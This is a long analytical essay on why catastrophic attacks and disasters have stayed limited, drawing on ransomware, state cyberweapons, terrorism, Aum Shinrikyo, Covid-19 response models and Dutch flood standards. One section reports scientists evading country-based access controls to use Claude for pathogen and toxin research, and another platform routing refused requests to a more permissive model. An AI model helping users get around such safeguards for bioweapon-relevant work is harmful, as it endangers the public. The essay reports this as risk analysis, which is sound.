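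Ransom income is a poor measure of damage. The Record puts the economic damage from a single attack in 2025, on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, at more than $2.5 billion, about three times the known ransom income of all gangs that year. Gangs don't bear the cost of a stopped production line, so they have no reason to limit it as long as the victim can still pay. Wanting a ransom does discourage gangs from ruining their victims, but the damage can still be more than a hundred times the ransom, as it was at Change Healthcare.

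The damage per attack could fall if extortion gangs stop encrypting data, because a company whose data has only been copied can usually keep working. Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt* (2026) reports that attackers encrypted data in 78 percent of the extortion cases the team handled in 2025, down from around 90 percent or more in earlier years.

### A $6.3 billion theft and a fake ransom

In late October 2026, hackers took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The theft was more than seven times the total ransom payments traced for 2025. Binance closed for several days and replaced the coins from its reserves, while companies and investigators froze about $3 billion of the stolen money.

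A thief on this scale doesn't fit the earlier definition of a profit-seeking attacker well, because TraderTraitor had its money within minutes and didn't need Binance to reopen. It did need the stolen coins to keep their value, so a theft that destroyed confidence in cryptocurrency would have cost the thieves a lot too. Nobody knows how large such a theft would have to be. The firmest limit on what they could steal was the amount Binance held.

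North Korea also has less to fear from the police than a gang does, and it is already under heavy sanctions. Greig cites a researcher who says TraderTraitor quickly sells what it steals to Chinese money launderers, who then bear the risk of having it frozen. Chainalysis attributes almost 90 percent of the losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 to North Korea. The average reported loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026.

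Unlike a factory shutdown, a theft mostly moves wealth from one owner to another, and the worst harm may come from what the thief buys with it. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that American agencies have repeatedly warned that stolen cryptocurrency is a major source of money for North Korea's weapons programs. A classification by motive would count such a theft as an ordinary crime for profit, even if the proceeds paid for nuclear weapons.

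Attackers can also fake their motives. NotPetya, the Russian malware of 2017, demanded $300 in bitcoin from each victim, but it was built to destroy data. Its makers could not restore the files, because the code that victims were supposed to send with their payment was random and unrelated to the decryption key. A database that sorted attacks by their ransom notes would therefore misclassify NotPetya, the costliest cyber event since 2009, as extortion.

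### Governments

Governments have the most destructive weapons and usually a lot to lose. They have to consider retaliation and blowback, meaning harm that a weapon does to the side that used it. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials planned a cyberattack to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts, then dropped it for fear of disrupting banks in other countries. The makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, programmed it to do harm only where it found a particular arrangement of equipment and to stop spreading after a set date. It infected around 100,000 computers and left nearly all of them undamaged.

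Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* estimates that cyber catastrophes caused by state actors led to $40 billion in losses over 26 years, or about $1.5 billion a year. That is roughly a ninth of the losses he counts from all 24 large cyber events since 1998. He writes that fear of a runaway cyber weapon has led to considerable restraint.

The $40 billion figure is uncertain. NotPetya and Yaha account for $34.7 billion in Johansmeyer's list, so they make up most of the total if he counts both as state attacks. Yaha was a 2003 worm that he thinks may be the only large case of cyberwar. Its figure rests on a single published estimate, and Indian hackers seem to have written the worm to attack Pakistani websites, with or without their government's involvement.

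Low total damage is also weak evidence of restraint. *Is the Fear of Cyberwar Worse Than Cyberwar Itself?* (Johansmeyer, 2023) describes Russia's 2008 cyberattacks on Georgia, which took websites down for an average of two hours and 15 minutes. A 2015 attack on the Ukrainian power grid cut off more than 230,000 people for up to six hours. For comparison, Hurricane Ida left about 430,000 households in Louisiana without power for more than a week. But Russia has fired missiles at the same Ukrainian grid since 2022, so it can hardly have held back its hackers out of concern for the damage. More likely, large cyberattacks are difficult, Ukraine defended itself well, or missiles worked better.

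The evidence for restraint is stronger with biological weapons, because the Soviet Union had the ability to use them. It employed thousands of people in a secret program and prepared smallpox as a weapon, but it never started an epidemic in an enemy country. A contagious disease would have been hard to keep out of the Soviet Union, and the enemy could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Deterrence can keep a government from using a weapon, but it doesn't prevent leaks like the one in 1979, when anthrax escaped from one of the program's plants in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

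### People who wanted mass death

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) use the title term for attempts by terrorists to cause human extinction or the worldwide collapse of civilization. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* divides the possible aims more finely into killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting an apocalyptic war and causing extinction. Which aim attackers have affects their choice of weapon. The American group RISE wanted to kill nearly everyone and repopulate the planet with its own members, so a weapon that made the Earth uninhabitable would have been useless to it.

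Some extreme environmentalists and religious sects have shared such aims. *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) adds lone killers who want as many victims as possible, and negative utilitarians, who hold that reducing suffering matters most and might conclude that ending all life is best. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no group that has adopted this last view as its program. They think at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people will want to exterminate humanity, but that one person would find this much harder than a group would. Forming a group requires finding several people who share the goal. They conclude that such terrorists have had far more ambition than ability, and that the risk is extremely low for now.

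*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists and other violent groups or individuals to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, 263 of which succeeded. Of the 130 attempts that involved biological agents, 26 succeeded. Hardly any of these people were trying to start an epidemic. Righetti also cites a search that found about two cases in 30 years of science graduates who might have tried to start one if they had been able to.

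Most terrorists have had aims that a pandemic would not serve. They want attention, recruits or a change of policy, all of which depend on people surviving. A bomb is also much easier to make than a virus, and a contagious disease would kill the terrorists' own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State both directed their scientists toward weapons that don't spread from person to person. Righetti notes that only about a quarter of terrorist attacks in Europe, and about a tenth in the United States, killed anyone. He attributes this mainly to poor planning, but it could also be because many of the attackers didn't intend to kill.

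Righetti estimates that one in 100 million people able to make an epidemic virus would try to in a given year. This rate is for most people, and he uses one 30 times higher for biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience. His range for each rate spans about a factor of 100. The public record probably misses many attempts. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or one every three years, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

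### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a huge scale and had the money to try. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could prevent, then said that only they would survive it, and finally said that they should start it. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* dates the last change to 1990, when the sect spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in three other countries. It bought a military helicopter, and land in Australia where it hoped to mine uranium.

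The biological weapons of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, hurt nobody, as far as anyone knows. Its members made tons of material they believed contained botulinum toxin, and later anthrax, and sprayed it around Tokyo from trucks. Some of them breathed it in by accident and stayed healthy. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Aum then turned to sarin, a nerve gas, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

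Defense had little to do with Aum's failure. Neighbors complained in 1993 about a foul smell and a jelly-like rain from one of its buildings, and the police took samples but didn't test them until after the subway attack. The police did slow the program once, by accident. When they arrested three leaders for land fraud in 1990, Aum expected a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities, and didn't resume serious work until 1992.

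*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concluded that mass-casualty biological attacks are much harder than many people had claimed. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) later drew on key insiders' accounts in *Aum Shinrikyo*. Bleek, who worked on an early stage of that study, thinks bungling explains Aum's failure about as well as the task's difficulty does. The head of the program had studied virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. If Bleek is right, a better-trained group with the same money might have succeeded, as might Aum with expert advice. Aum also kept trying for years after its first failures, so difficulty alone did not discourage it.

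### Scientists who hid where they were

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Two involved research that could make a virus more dangerous. The third involved a grant application for work centered on weakening a virus, and the fourth a collection of venom compounds meant for new painkillers and other drugs. In the fifth, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national program and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) summarizes the five cases as requests for help enhancing pathogens or toxins, which is accurate for only some of them.

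All five users had got around controls that block access from certain countries. This is weaker evidence of bad intent than it sounds, because a scientist in one of those countries who only wanted to make a vaccine would have had to do the same. It is more worrying that the first project was to take place at a military research institute, and that its researchers used a platform that later relied on a more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

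Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and does not treat the cases as a sign of an imminent threat. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld names and countries partly because it was unsure of the scientists' aims. The scientists themselves may not know what their work is for. Most people in the Soviet program believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

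The five cases, which Anthropic chose as its most notable, all involved working scientists. They show that scientists with ties to governments want this kind of help enough to evade controls for it, but not how many people want to start an epidemic. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A terrorist who wanted the same help might ask openly and get blocked, or might sound like these scientists.

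### If the ability becomes cheap

Attacks may have done limited damage so far because few people wanted to do great harm, because those who wanted to were unable, or because somebody stopped them. The expected number of successful attacks per year is roughly the number of people able to carry one out, times the share of them who try, times the share of attempts that defenders fail to stop. Making attacks easier to carry out raises the first number, but how much that increases successful attacks depends on why past damage was limited.

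| Reason for a mild record | What the record should contain | Effect of cheap ability |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of will | Capable attackers who stop short | More crime for profit, few more attempts at mass killing |
| Lack of ability | Serious attempts that fail by themselves | Attempts like the failed ones begin to succeed |
| Good defense | Attempts that defenders stop | More attempts, and harm if defenders don't keep up |

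Ransomware gangs and most governments belong mainly in the first row, and Aum belongs in the second. The third row is the hardest to check, because police and intelligence agencies keep secret many of the plots they stop.

In computer crime, the ability has already become cheaper. The Record reports that the average price of access to a company's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Anthropic found that individual criminals and an activist had used AI to run campaigns against many victims, which a year earlier would have taken a skilled team. They mostly stole data and demanded money. Criminals who broke into an energy company claimed that they could control the electric car chargers in its customers' homes, which would be more useful to a saboteur than to a thief. So far this fits the first row. But even if one newly capable attacker in 10,000 wanted destruction, there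 would be a 90 percent chance that the first 1,000 included none.

Biology is further behind. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, thinks the most immediate danger from AI in this field is that it lowers barriers for inexperienced people. Kaelber expects the teams and budgets needed to design a dangerous virus to keep shrinking, but points out that an attacker would still need materials from suppliers, who can refuse.

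Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could now make an epidemic virus and carry out an attack with it, and that the chance of one person or a very small group causing an epidemic this way is 0.15 percent per year. In his scenario, AI teaches another 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus and helps them plan the attack. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to about 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to about 1 percent, because he assumes that the newcomers, who are mostly not specialists, are less likely to try. He also doubles the rate at which nonspecialists try, because he thinks people attempt more when they expect to succeed. If he is right, people have lacked the will to attack partly because they lacked the ability, and with better tools more of them would try than the past record suggests.

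At Righetti's lowest rate, even 100 million capable people would make about one attempt a year. In Bostrom's scenario of a weapon that anyone could make, the same rate would mean about 80 attempts a year, and Righetti's range for it gives 24 to 2,400. That scenario is an extreme case for viruses, since nobody expects everyone to have a virus laboratory.

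## Whether societies' responses limit the damage

If one infection became two every three days and nothing slowed it down, everyone on Earth would be infected after 99 days. No epidemic has done that, because people stay home when they hear that others are dying, officials close schools, and scientists look for treatments. The optimists' best argument is that people and institutions nearly always react once an attack or epidemic is under way, so damage doesn't keep growing at its early rate. This adaptive response doesn't depend on what the attacker wants, so it can limit the damage from accidents and from attacks aimed at destruction, which attackers' restraint cannot.

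### Epidemics that level off

In the standard model of an epidemic, people behave the same way however many of them are dying. Infections rise to a single peak, then fall once so many people are immune that each patient infects fewer than one other. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks* that Covid-19 deaths in many American states instead rose quickly and then fell slowly or stayed level, although most people had not yet been infected.

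Their model adds the assumption that people reduce their contacts when daily deaths are high and resume them when deaths fall. Transmission is divided by

$$1 + \left(\frac{\delta}{\delta_c}\right)^k$$

where $\delta$ is the current number of deaths per day, $\delta_c$ is the number at which people cut transmission in half, and $k$ is how sharply they react. If each patient would infect $R_0$ others in a population that took no precautions, infections stop growing when this expression equals $R_0$. Deaths then level off at about

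$$\delta \approx \delta_c (R_0 - 1)^{1/k}$$

In a population of 10 million with $\delta_c = 50$, $R_0 = 3$ and $k = 2$, deaths plateau at about 71 a day instead of peaking. Below that number people relax and infections rise, and above it they take more care and infections fall.

The formula doesn't include how deadly the disease is. A virus that killed 10 percent of the people it infected would level off at the same 71 deaths a day as one that killed 1 percent, because people would react to it after a tenth as many infections. This is the clearest form of the optimists' argument that a more dangerous disease provokes a stronger response.

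But people in the model react to deaths, which come weeks after infections. Weitz and colleagues found that longer hospital stays before death made the epidemic overshoot the plateau and then oscillate around it. If infections double every three days and patients die after three weeks, daily infections will have grown 128-fold by the time the first patients die. A very deadly virus could do enormous damage during that first overshoot.

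A plateau also postpones many deaths without preventing them. If nobody in the example changed their behavior, a virus that kills 1 percent of the people it infects would infect about 94 percent of the population and kill 94,000 people. If people do respond, the epidemic would last about five years, until two-thirds of the population is immune, and kill about 67,000. Preventing more deaths requires a vaccine, a better treatment or a lasting change in behavior.

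People also get tired of precautions. Weitz and colleagues compared deaths with phone location data from 17 states and found that in nearly all of them, people had started moving around more before deaths peaked. Adding fatigue to the model reproduced this. If people went back to their old habits completely, the epidemic continued until most of them were immune, but if they kept up precautions such as masks, deaths fell after a single peak. *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026) finds that with human birth and death rates and plausible fatigue, awareness has almost no effect on how common the disease eventually becomes, although it still affects the early waves.

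### Deaths averted during Covid-19

To estimate how many deaths a response prevented, researchers have to guess what people would have done without it. In *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19*, Atkeson and Kissler (2024) started from blood samples showing that fewer than 20 percent of Americans had been infected by January 2021. About two-thirds of Americans got a vaccine before their first infection, which made that infection much less dangerous. They fitted a model in which people take more care as daily deaths rise, then reran it without vaccines and without the change in behavior.

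| Simulation of the United States, February 2020 to February 2024 | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Changed behavior and vaccines | 1.18 million |
| Changed behavior, no vaccines | 1.98 million |
| Vaccines, no earlier change in behavior | 3.35 million |

Atkeson and Kissler credit behavior changes and vaccines together with saving close to 800,000 lives. Behavior changes alone would have delayed most infections without preventing them, and vaccines alone would have come too late for most people. Comparison with the last row would put the benefit at more than 2 million lives, but they reject that comparison because deaths in that simulation peak at over 60,000 a day, and they think people would have reacted to that even if no government had told them to.

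The duration of the response was unexpected. A prominent 2006 study of pandemic influenza had concluded that vaccines would have almost no effect if vaccination began more than 120 days after the first case worldwide.

Estimates for Europe are more disputed. *The coronavirus response* describes a study in which a team at Imperial College London estimated that public measures in 11 countries had averted 3.1 million deaths by May 2020 and that lockdowns had cut transmission by 81 percent. Weitz and colleagues point out that this analysis doesn't account for voluntary changes in behavior, so their effects are attributed to government measures. Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, object that transmission also falls automatically as fewer people remain to infect, and that the Imperial model contradicts this.

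*Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2020) uses the dates of deaths to estimate when those people were infected. Wood found that fatal infections were probably already falling before Britain's full lockdown began on March 24, 2020, and that they started to fall in Sweden, which had no such lockdown, only a day or two later. He got the same result for Britain from the Imperial team's model after loosening its assumptions. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* rejects the criticism that the lockdown was a mistake, though it says earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

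How bad the worst outcomes get depends more on whether anyone responds in time than on who deserves credit for the response. *Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change* estimates that Spain, which had 23,467 deaths in the first 50 days of its epidemic, would have had about 175,000 with no response. It estimates that there would have been about 11,400 deaths if people had changed their behavior two weeks earlier without any government rules, and about 3,500 if the government had imposed a shutdown at that earlier date.

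Worldwide estimates for vaccines differ even more. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimate that vaccines averted 14.4 million deaths in the first year based on reported deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths. They fitted a model to 185 countries and territories, then removed the vaccines while keeping each country's transmission trend the same. People without vaccines would probably have been more careful, so these figures are likely too high.

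Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines saved only 2.5 million lives over almost four years, with a range from 1.4 to 4.0 million. For each age group, they multiplied the number of people vaccinated by the share who would otherwise have caught the virus, its fatality rate and the effectiveness of the vaccines. They assumed that only 20 percent of people would have been infected by November 2021 without vaccines, and they counted only deaths prevented among the vaccinated. Their total looks low, because Atkeson and Kissler's estimate for the United States alone is almost a third of it, but even the bottom of their range is more than a million lives.

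### Reversing a cyberattack

*Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (Johansmeyer, 2024) argues that reversibility, or how easily victims can undo the damage, limits the cost of cyberattacks. Hurricane Ida destroyed more than 22,000 power poles and 5,261 transformers in 2021, and crews had to reach and replace them one by one. After the 2015 cyberattack on the Ukrainian grid, power came back within hours because the lines were still standing. Restoring a computer network is hard work, but it doesn't require physical rebuilding on the scale that a natural disaster can.

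In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) compares feared cyberattacks with blackouts that had other causes. A 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, but it cost less than $10 billion and there was little looting. In a 2015 scenario from Lloyd's of London, a cyberattack cuts power to 93 million people and costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. Johansmeyer doubts that a blackout affecting about twice as many people could cost more than 24 times as much.

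However, the length of a blackout could explain much of that gap. In the Lloyd's scenario, malware physically damages generators, and some areas have no power for weeks. A blackout that lasted about a day is a poor test of damage that is so hard to reverse. People's reactions can also make a blackout worse. By one estimate he cites, unrest caused up to 80 percent of the economic damage from New York's 1977 blackout, though the blackouts of 1965 and 2003 caused no unrest.

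The shipping company Maersk recovered quickly from the NotPetya malware, but partly by luck. It reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, much faster than rebuilding after a hurricane, and put its losses at up to $300 million. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in 2018 that the malware had wiped every copy of the database controlling access to Maersk's network except one in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had happened to disconnect it.

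Some cyberattacks cause harm that reinstalling software can't undo, such as wrecked machines and deaths. Stuxnet destroyed around 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and in a 2007 test American engineers wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands to its circuit breakers. After a 2024 ransomware attack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, one hospital trust concluded that a delayed result had contributed to a patient's death. Johansmeyer notes that such deaths and physical damage have been rare. Their rarity is good evidence about typical attacks, but weaker evidence about an attacker who deliberately chooses irreversible damage.

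Attackers have already tried to prevent recovery. In April 2022, Russian hackers targeted the Ukrainian grid with malware meant to make power harder to restore. The attack could have cut off 2 million people, but it failed, and Johansmeyer thinks it would probably have lasted less than a week even if it had succeeded. That November, Russian missiles and other conventional weapons left 4.5 million Ukrainians without power.

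### Responses to hijacking

On September 11, the passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 fought back within half an hour of the hijacking. Hijackers took over the plane at 9:28 in the morning. The passengers learned about the earlier crashes by phone, discussed what to do, and rushed the cockpit at 9:57. Six minutes later, the hijackers crashed the plane before it reached its target, killing all 40 passengers and crew.

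The flight had taken off more than 25 minutes late. If it had left on time, the passengers might have had too little warning to work out what the hijackers intended. People on the first plane had no warning, since nobody had yet seen such an attack.

Passengers kept resisting afterward. Together with crew members, they overpowered a man who tried to set off a bomb in his shoe in December 2001 and another with a bomb in his underwear in December 2009. The old advice to cooperate with hijackers no longer made sense, and news reports spread the new response faster than any training program could have.

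The effect of official security is harder to measure. Governments added stronger cockpit doors, more air marshals and stricter screening, and nobody has repeated the September 11 attack. But these changes came at about the same time, and nobody knows how many attempts they deterred. In 2006, the criminologist Cynthia Lum and two colleagues searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations of counterterrorism measures. The evidence suggested that metal detectors had reduced hijackings, but that some terrorists had switched to other kinds of attack.

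In 2015, undercover investigators got fake weapons and explosives past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Screening may still deter attackers who don't know how often it fails, but it is probably not the main reason that no attack like September 11 has happened since. Stronger cockpit doors, passengers' resistance, and a shortage of people willing and able to try are more likely explanations.

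### Why delay usually matters more than strength

Harm that doubles every three days grows about 1,000-fold in 30 days and a million-fold in 60. Suppose it starts at one unit per day, doubles every three days until a response begins on day $T$, and then halves every $h$ days. The total is approximately

$$2^{T/3} \times \frac{3 + h}{\ln 2}$$

| Response begins | Harm then halves every 3 days | Every 6 days | Every 12 days |
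|---|---|---|---|
| Day 21 | 1,100 | 1,700 | 2,800 |
| Day 30 | 8,900 | 13,300 | 22,200 |
| Day 39 | 71,000 | 106,000 | 177,000 |
| Day 60 | 9 million | 14 million | 23 million |

A weak response on day 30 leads to less than a third of the harm that a strong response on day 39 does. Waiting nine days multiplies the total harm by eight, while doubling the time that harm takes to fall by half always less than doubles the total. But strength matters a great deal near the threshold where growth turns into decline. A response that cuts $R$ from 3 to 1.2 leaves the epidemic growing, however early it begins.

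The growth rate in this example is realistic. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, found that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments introduced strong measures. The effect of a new measure typically took at least nine days to show up in the data. A government that started with mild measures and waited to see whether they worked could therefore face eight times as many daily cases before it tried anything stronger.

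By the formula, acting a week earlier would have cut the harm to a fifth. Most estimates for England show a smaller effect. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, calculated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, and waiting another week would have raised them to 132,800. The effect is smaller than in the formula, probably because people had already begun to keep their distance before the lockdown. Knock and colleagues also warn that an earlier lockdown could have left more people vulnerable to a second wave. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* gives a larger benefit for acting a week earlier, with 34,000 fewer deaths.

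Faster information can make a response more effective and less burdensome. In a simulation from *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, reducing the delay in measuring infections from 14 days to 2 cut total cases by 80 percent and slightly lowered the average severity of restrictions.

### What a response needs

Responders need warning and enough time to act on it. They also need to survive the initial attack, have spare people and supplies, and be trusted by the public. An attack can prevent any of these conditions from being met.

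| Condition | Attack that would deny it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | One that stays hidden | The SolarWinds spies, who went unnoticed for months |
| Time | One that spreads faster than people can react | The Slammer worm of 2003 |
| Surviving responders | One aimed at the responders first | Hamas overrunning the division near Gaza |
| Spare capacity | Many attacks at the same time | Epidemics started in many cities at once |
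| Trust | One that uses or discredits official channels | Malware in official software updates |

The Slammer worm initially doubled the number of computers it had infected every 8.5 seconds and reached about 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, leaving people little time to coordinate a response. It caused limited harm mainly because it carried no code to destroy data; the victims' response contributed little.

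A warning helps only if people believe it applies to them. Atkeson and Kissler write that New York City reacted late to Covid-19 despite clear warnings from Italy a few weeks earlier. Deaths in New York then seemed to change behavior in the rest of the United States much more than deaths in Europe had. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that limited testing hid how far the virus had spread in Britain, and that the health department gave misleading assurances.

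Spare capacity usually comes from places the disaster didn't reach. After a hurricane, utilities elsewhere send repair crews, but they would keep those crews at home if their own grids were down. Money can run short too. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Bad decisions have consequences*, notes that companies rely on insurance to pay for recovery from cyberattacks, and that cyber insurers pass about half their business to reinsurers, whose main concern is natural disasters. A series of expensive disasters could leave less money for insuring against cyberattacks.

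Trust can decline after a successful response. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that reports of ministers and advisers breaking the rules undermined public confidence. The Colorado Sun reports that Atkeson worries the next pandemic will be deadlier but that "people will ignore it" because they think they overreacted to Covid-19. He and Kissler write that nobody can yet predict how people will behave in the next epidemic.

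An attacker would struggle to deny responders all these conditions at once. Rapid harm usually attracts attention, and attacking many places takes more preparation, which someone might notice. But an attacker may need to deny only one, because responders who never learn of an attack can't use their time, supplies or public trust against it. HIV spread unnoticed for decades and has killed tens of millions of people, although it spreads slowly and nobody designed it to escape detection.

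### Removing the tail or thinning it

Whether a response removes the tail depends on how late it can come. Suppose that damage grows exponentially and that a response strong enough to stop it has the same chance of starting on any given day. This is mathematically the same as the earlier model in which terrorists plan larger attacks while the police try to catch them, so damage again follows a power law. If the damage doubles every $d$ days and the average delay is $D$ days, the tail exponent is

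$$a = \frac{d}{D \ln 2}$$

With a doubling time of three days and an average delay of ten, $a$ is 0.43, which means the tail is extremely heavy. Cutting the average delay to three days raises $a$ to 1.44. With this doubling time, the mean loss is finite only if the average delay is less than about 4.3 days. If the damage took 30 days to double, a ten-day average delay would give an $a$ of 4.3, and enormous losses would be very rare. In all these cases the response only thins the tail, because there is always some chance that it comes much too late.

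A guaranteed deadline for stopping an attack's growth rules out the most extreme damage. If growth always stops by day 30, damage that doubles every three days can't exceed about 1,000 times its initial level. Victims of many cyberattacks can come close to setting such a deadline by disconnecting their networks and restoring data from copies that the attacker can't reach. Nobody can guarantee a deadline for a new virus, because the time needed to stop it depends on when doctors notice it, how people behave and how long a vaccine takes.

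A deadline that usually holds is much less reassuring. Suppose responders stop 99 of every 100 attacks by day 15, when the damage has grown 32-fold, but a shared failure completely disables the response to the remaining one. In records of ordinary attacks, damage would appear reliably limited to 32 times its initial level. The response would make the largest disasters 100 times rarer, but their maximum size would be the same as with no response.

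## Protections designed to limit the worst outcome

The Netherlands builds its flood defenses for water levels much higher than any it has measured. About 60 percent of the country could flood. Until the 1950s, the Dutch raised their dikes according to the highest water recorded nearby. After a storm surge killed 1,836 people in 1953, a government commission proposed instead that dikes in the densely populated west should hold back a water level that has only a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being exceeded.

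### How the Dutch set their standards

Since 2017, Dutch law has set a maximum yearly probability of flooding for each stretch of dike, from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2016) explains the calculation. Nobody living behind a dike should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood, so

$$P \times m \times (1-e) \le \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

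where $P$ is the yearly probability of a flood, $m$ is the share of people in the flooded area who would die, and $e$ is the share who would have left in time. In large, deep polders (low land enclosed by dikes), $m$ is about 1 percent. If nobody gets out, $P$ can be at most 1 in 1,000. In small, deep polders that fill quickly, $m$ can reach 10 percent, which lowers the limit to 1 in 10,000. Evacuating 90 percent of the people would raise both limits tenfold.

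Officials also calculate which standard minimizes the sum of building costs and expected flood damage, counting each death as €6.7 million. The stricter of the two results applies. Kind (2014) did this calculation for the whole country in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*. The original 1956 version of the method kept the probability of flooding fixed after each investment. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* shows that in a growing economy, the expected yearly loss should stay within fixed limits instead, so if the property behind a dike doubles in value, the acceptable probability of a flood falls by about half.

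The Dutch plan for extreme floods mostly because the expected damage justifies it. A flood in the west could cost tens of billions of euros, so even a very small probability of one is worth reducing. Officials gave extra weight to the number of people a single flood could kill on only six of the country's 234 stretches of flood defense. For the rest, a €1 billion flood once in 1,000 years counts the same as a €2 billion flood once in 2,000 years, because both cost an average of €1 million a year.

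The weak point is that engineers have to extrapolate from about a hundred years of measurements to estimate a water level expected once in 10,000 years.

Dikes mainly block floods. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection concludes that in the Netherlands, making floods less likely is almost always the most efficient way to reduce the risk. This works partly because floods, unlike attacks, aren't aimed at the weakest dike, and because a flood can't spread beyond the low-lying land. The country also has some measures to limit the damage from a flood, such as evacuation plans and the Diefdijk, an inland dike that would keep water from an upstream breach out of the next polder.

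### Which defenses block and which cap

The table sorts some common defenses by their main effect.

| Defense | Main effect | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| Screening passengers, emails or DNA orders | Blocks | Little once an attack gets through |
| Patching software | Blocks | Slows worms by leaving fewer computers to infect |
| Detecting intruders | Blocks if early enough | Caps by ending attacks already under way |
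| Offline backups | Cap | May discourage attackers who want a ransom |
| Network segmentation | Caps | Blocks access to the protected sections |
| Diverse suppliers | Cap | Give attackers more companies to break into |
| Respirators and clean indoor air | Cap an epidemic | Block some individual infections |

Network segmentation means dividing a computer network into sections so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others. The last row shows that the same measure can block harm at one scale and cap it at another. A respirator prevents a nurse from catching a virus, but across a country it limits an epidemic that has already started.

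Using diverse suppliers can make the worst outcome less likely without changing the average loss. Suppose every supplier of security software has a 1 percent chance per year of a failure that disables all its customers' computers. A country that relies on one supplier has a 1 percent chance per year of losing the use of all its computers. If it divides them equally between two suppliers that fail independently, it has about a 2 percent chance of losing half, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all of them. The expected loss is the same in both cases.

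### Trials of respirators

N95 respirators fit tightly around the face and filter out at least 95 percent of test particles. *Mechanisms Matter* reexamines a trial from the winter of 2009–2010 that compared three policies for hospital staff in Beijing: medical masks for the whole shift, N95s for the whole shift, and N95s only during high-risk procedures. About 17 percent of the staff in medical masks developed a respiratory illness, compared with 12 percent of those who wore N95s part of the time and 7 percent of those who wore them throughout. The illnesses were identified by symptoms, and the staff knew what they were wearing, which could have affected what they reported.

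*The efficacy of medical masks and respirators against respiratory infection* (MacIntyre, Chughtai and colleagues, 2017) combined this trial with a similar one, for a total of 3,591 people. Laboratory-confirmed viral infections were 54 percent less common among staff who wore N95s continuously than in a comparison group. But the comparison group wasn't randomized. According to *Cost-effectiveness analysis of N95 respirators and medical masks to protect healthcare workers*, the researchers thought it unethical to assign anyone to go without a mask, so they recruited staff from hospitals where few people wore them. Those hospitals may have differed in other ways.

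Other reviews found no clear advantage for N95s over medical masks. *Comparative effectiveness of N95 respirators and surgical/face masks in preventing airborne infections* pooled six randomized trials, many of them small, and found that N95s did not reduce viral infections more than medical masks did. Bartoszko, Farooqi and colleagues (2020), in *Medical masks vs N95 respirators for preventing COVID‐19 in healthcare workers*, estimated that the odds of a confirmed viral infection were 6 percent higher with medical masks, with an interval from 10 percent lower to 25 percent higher. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

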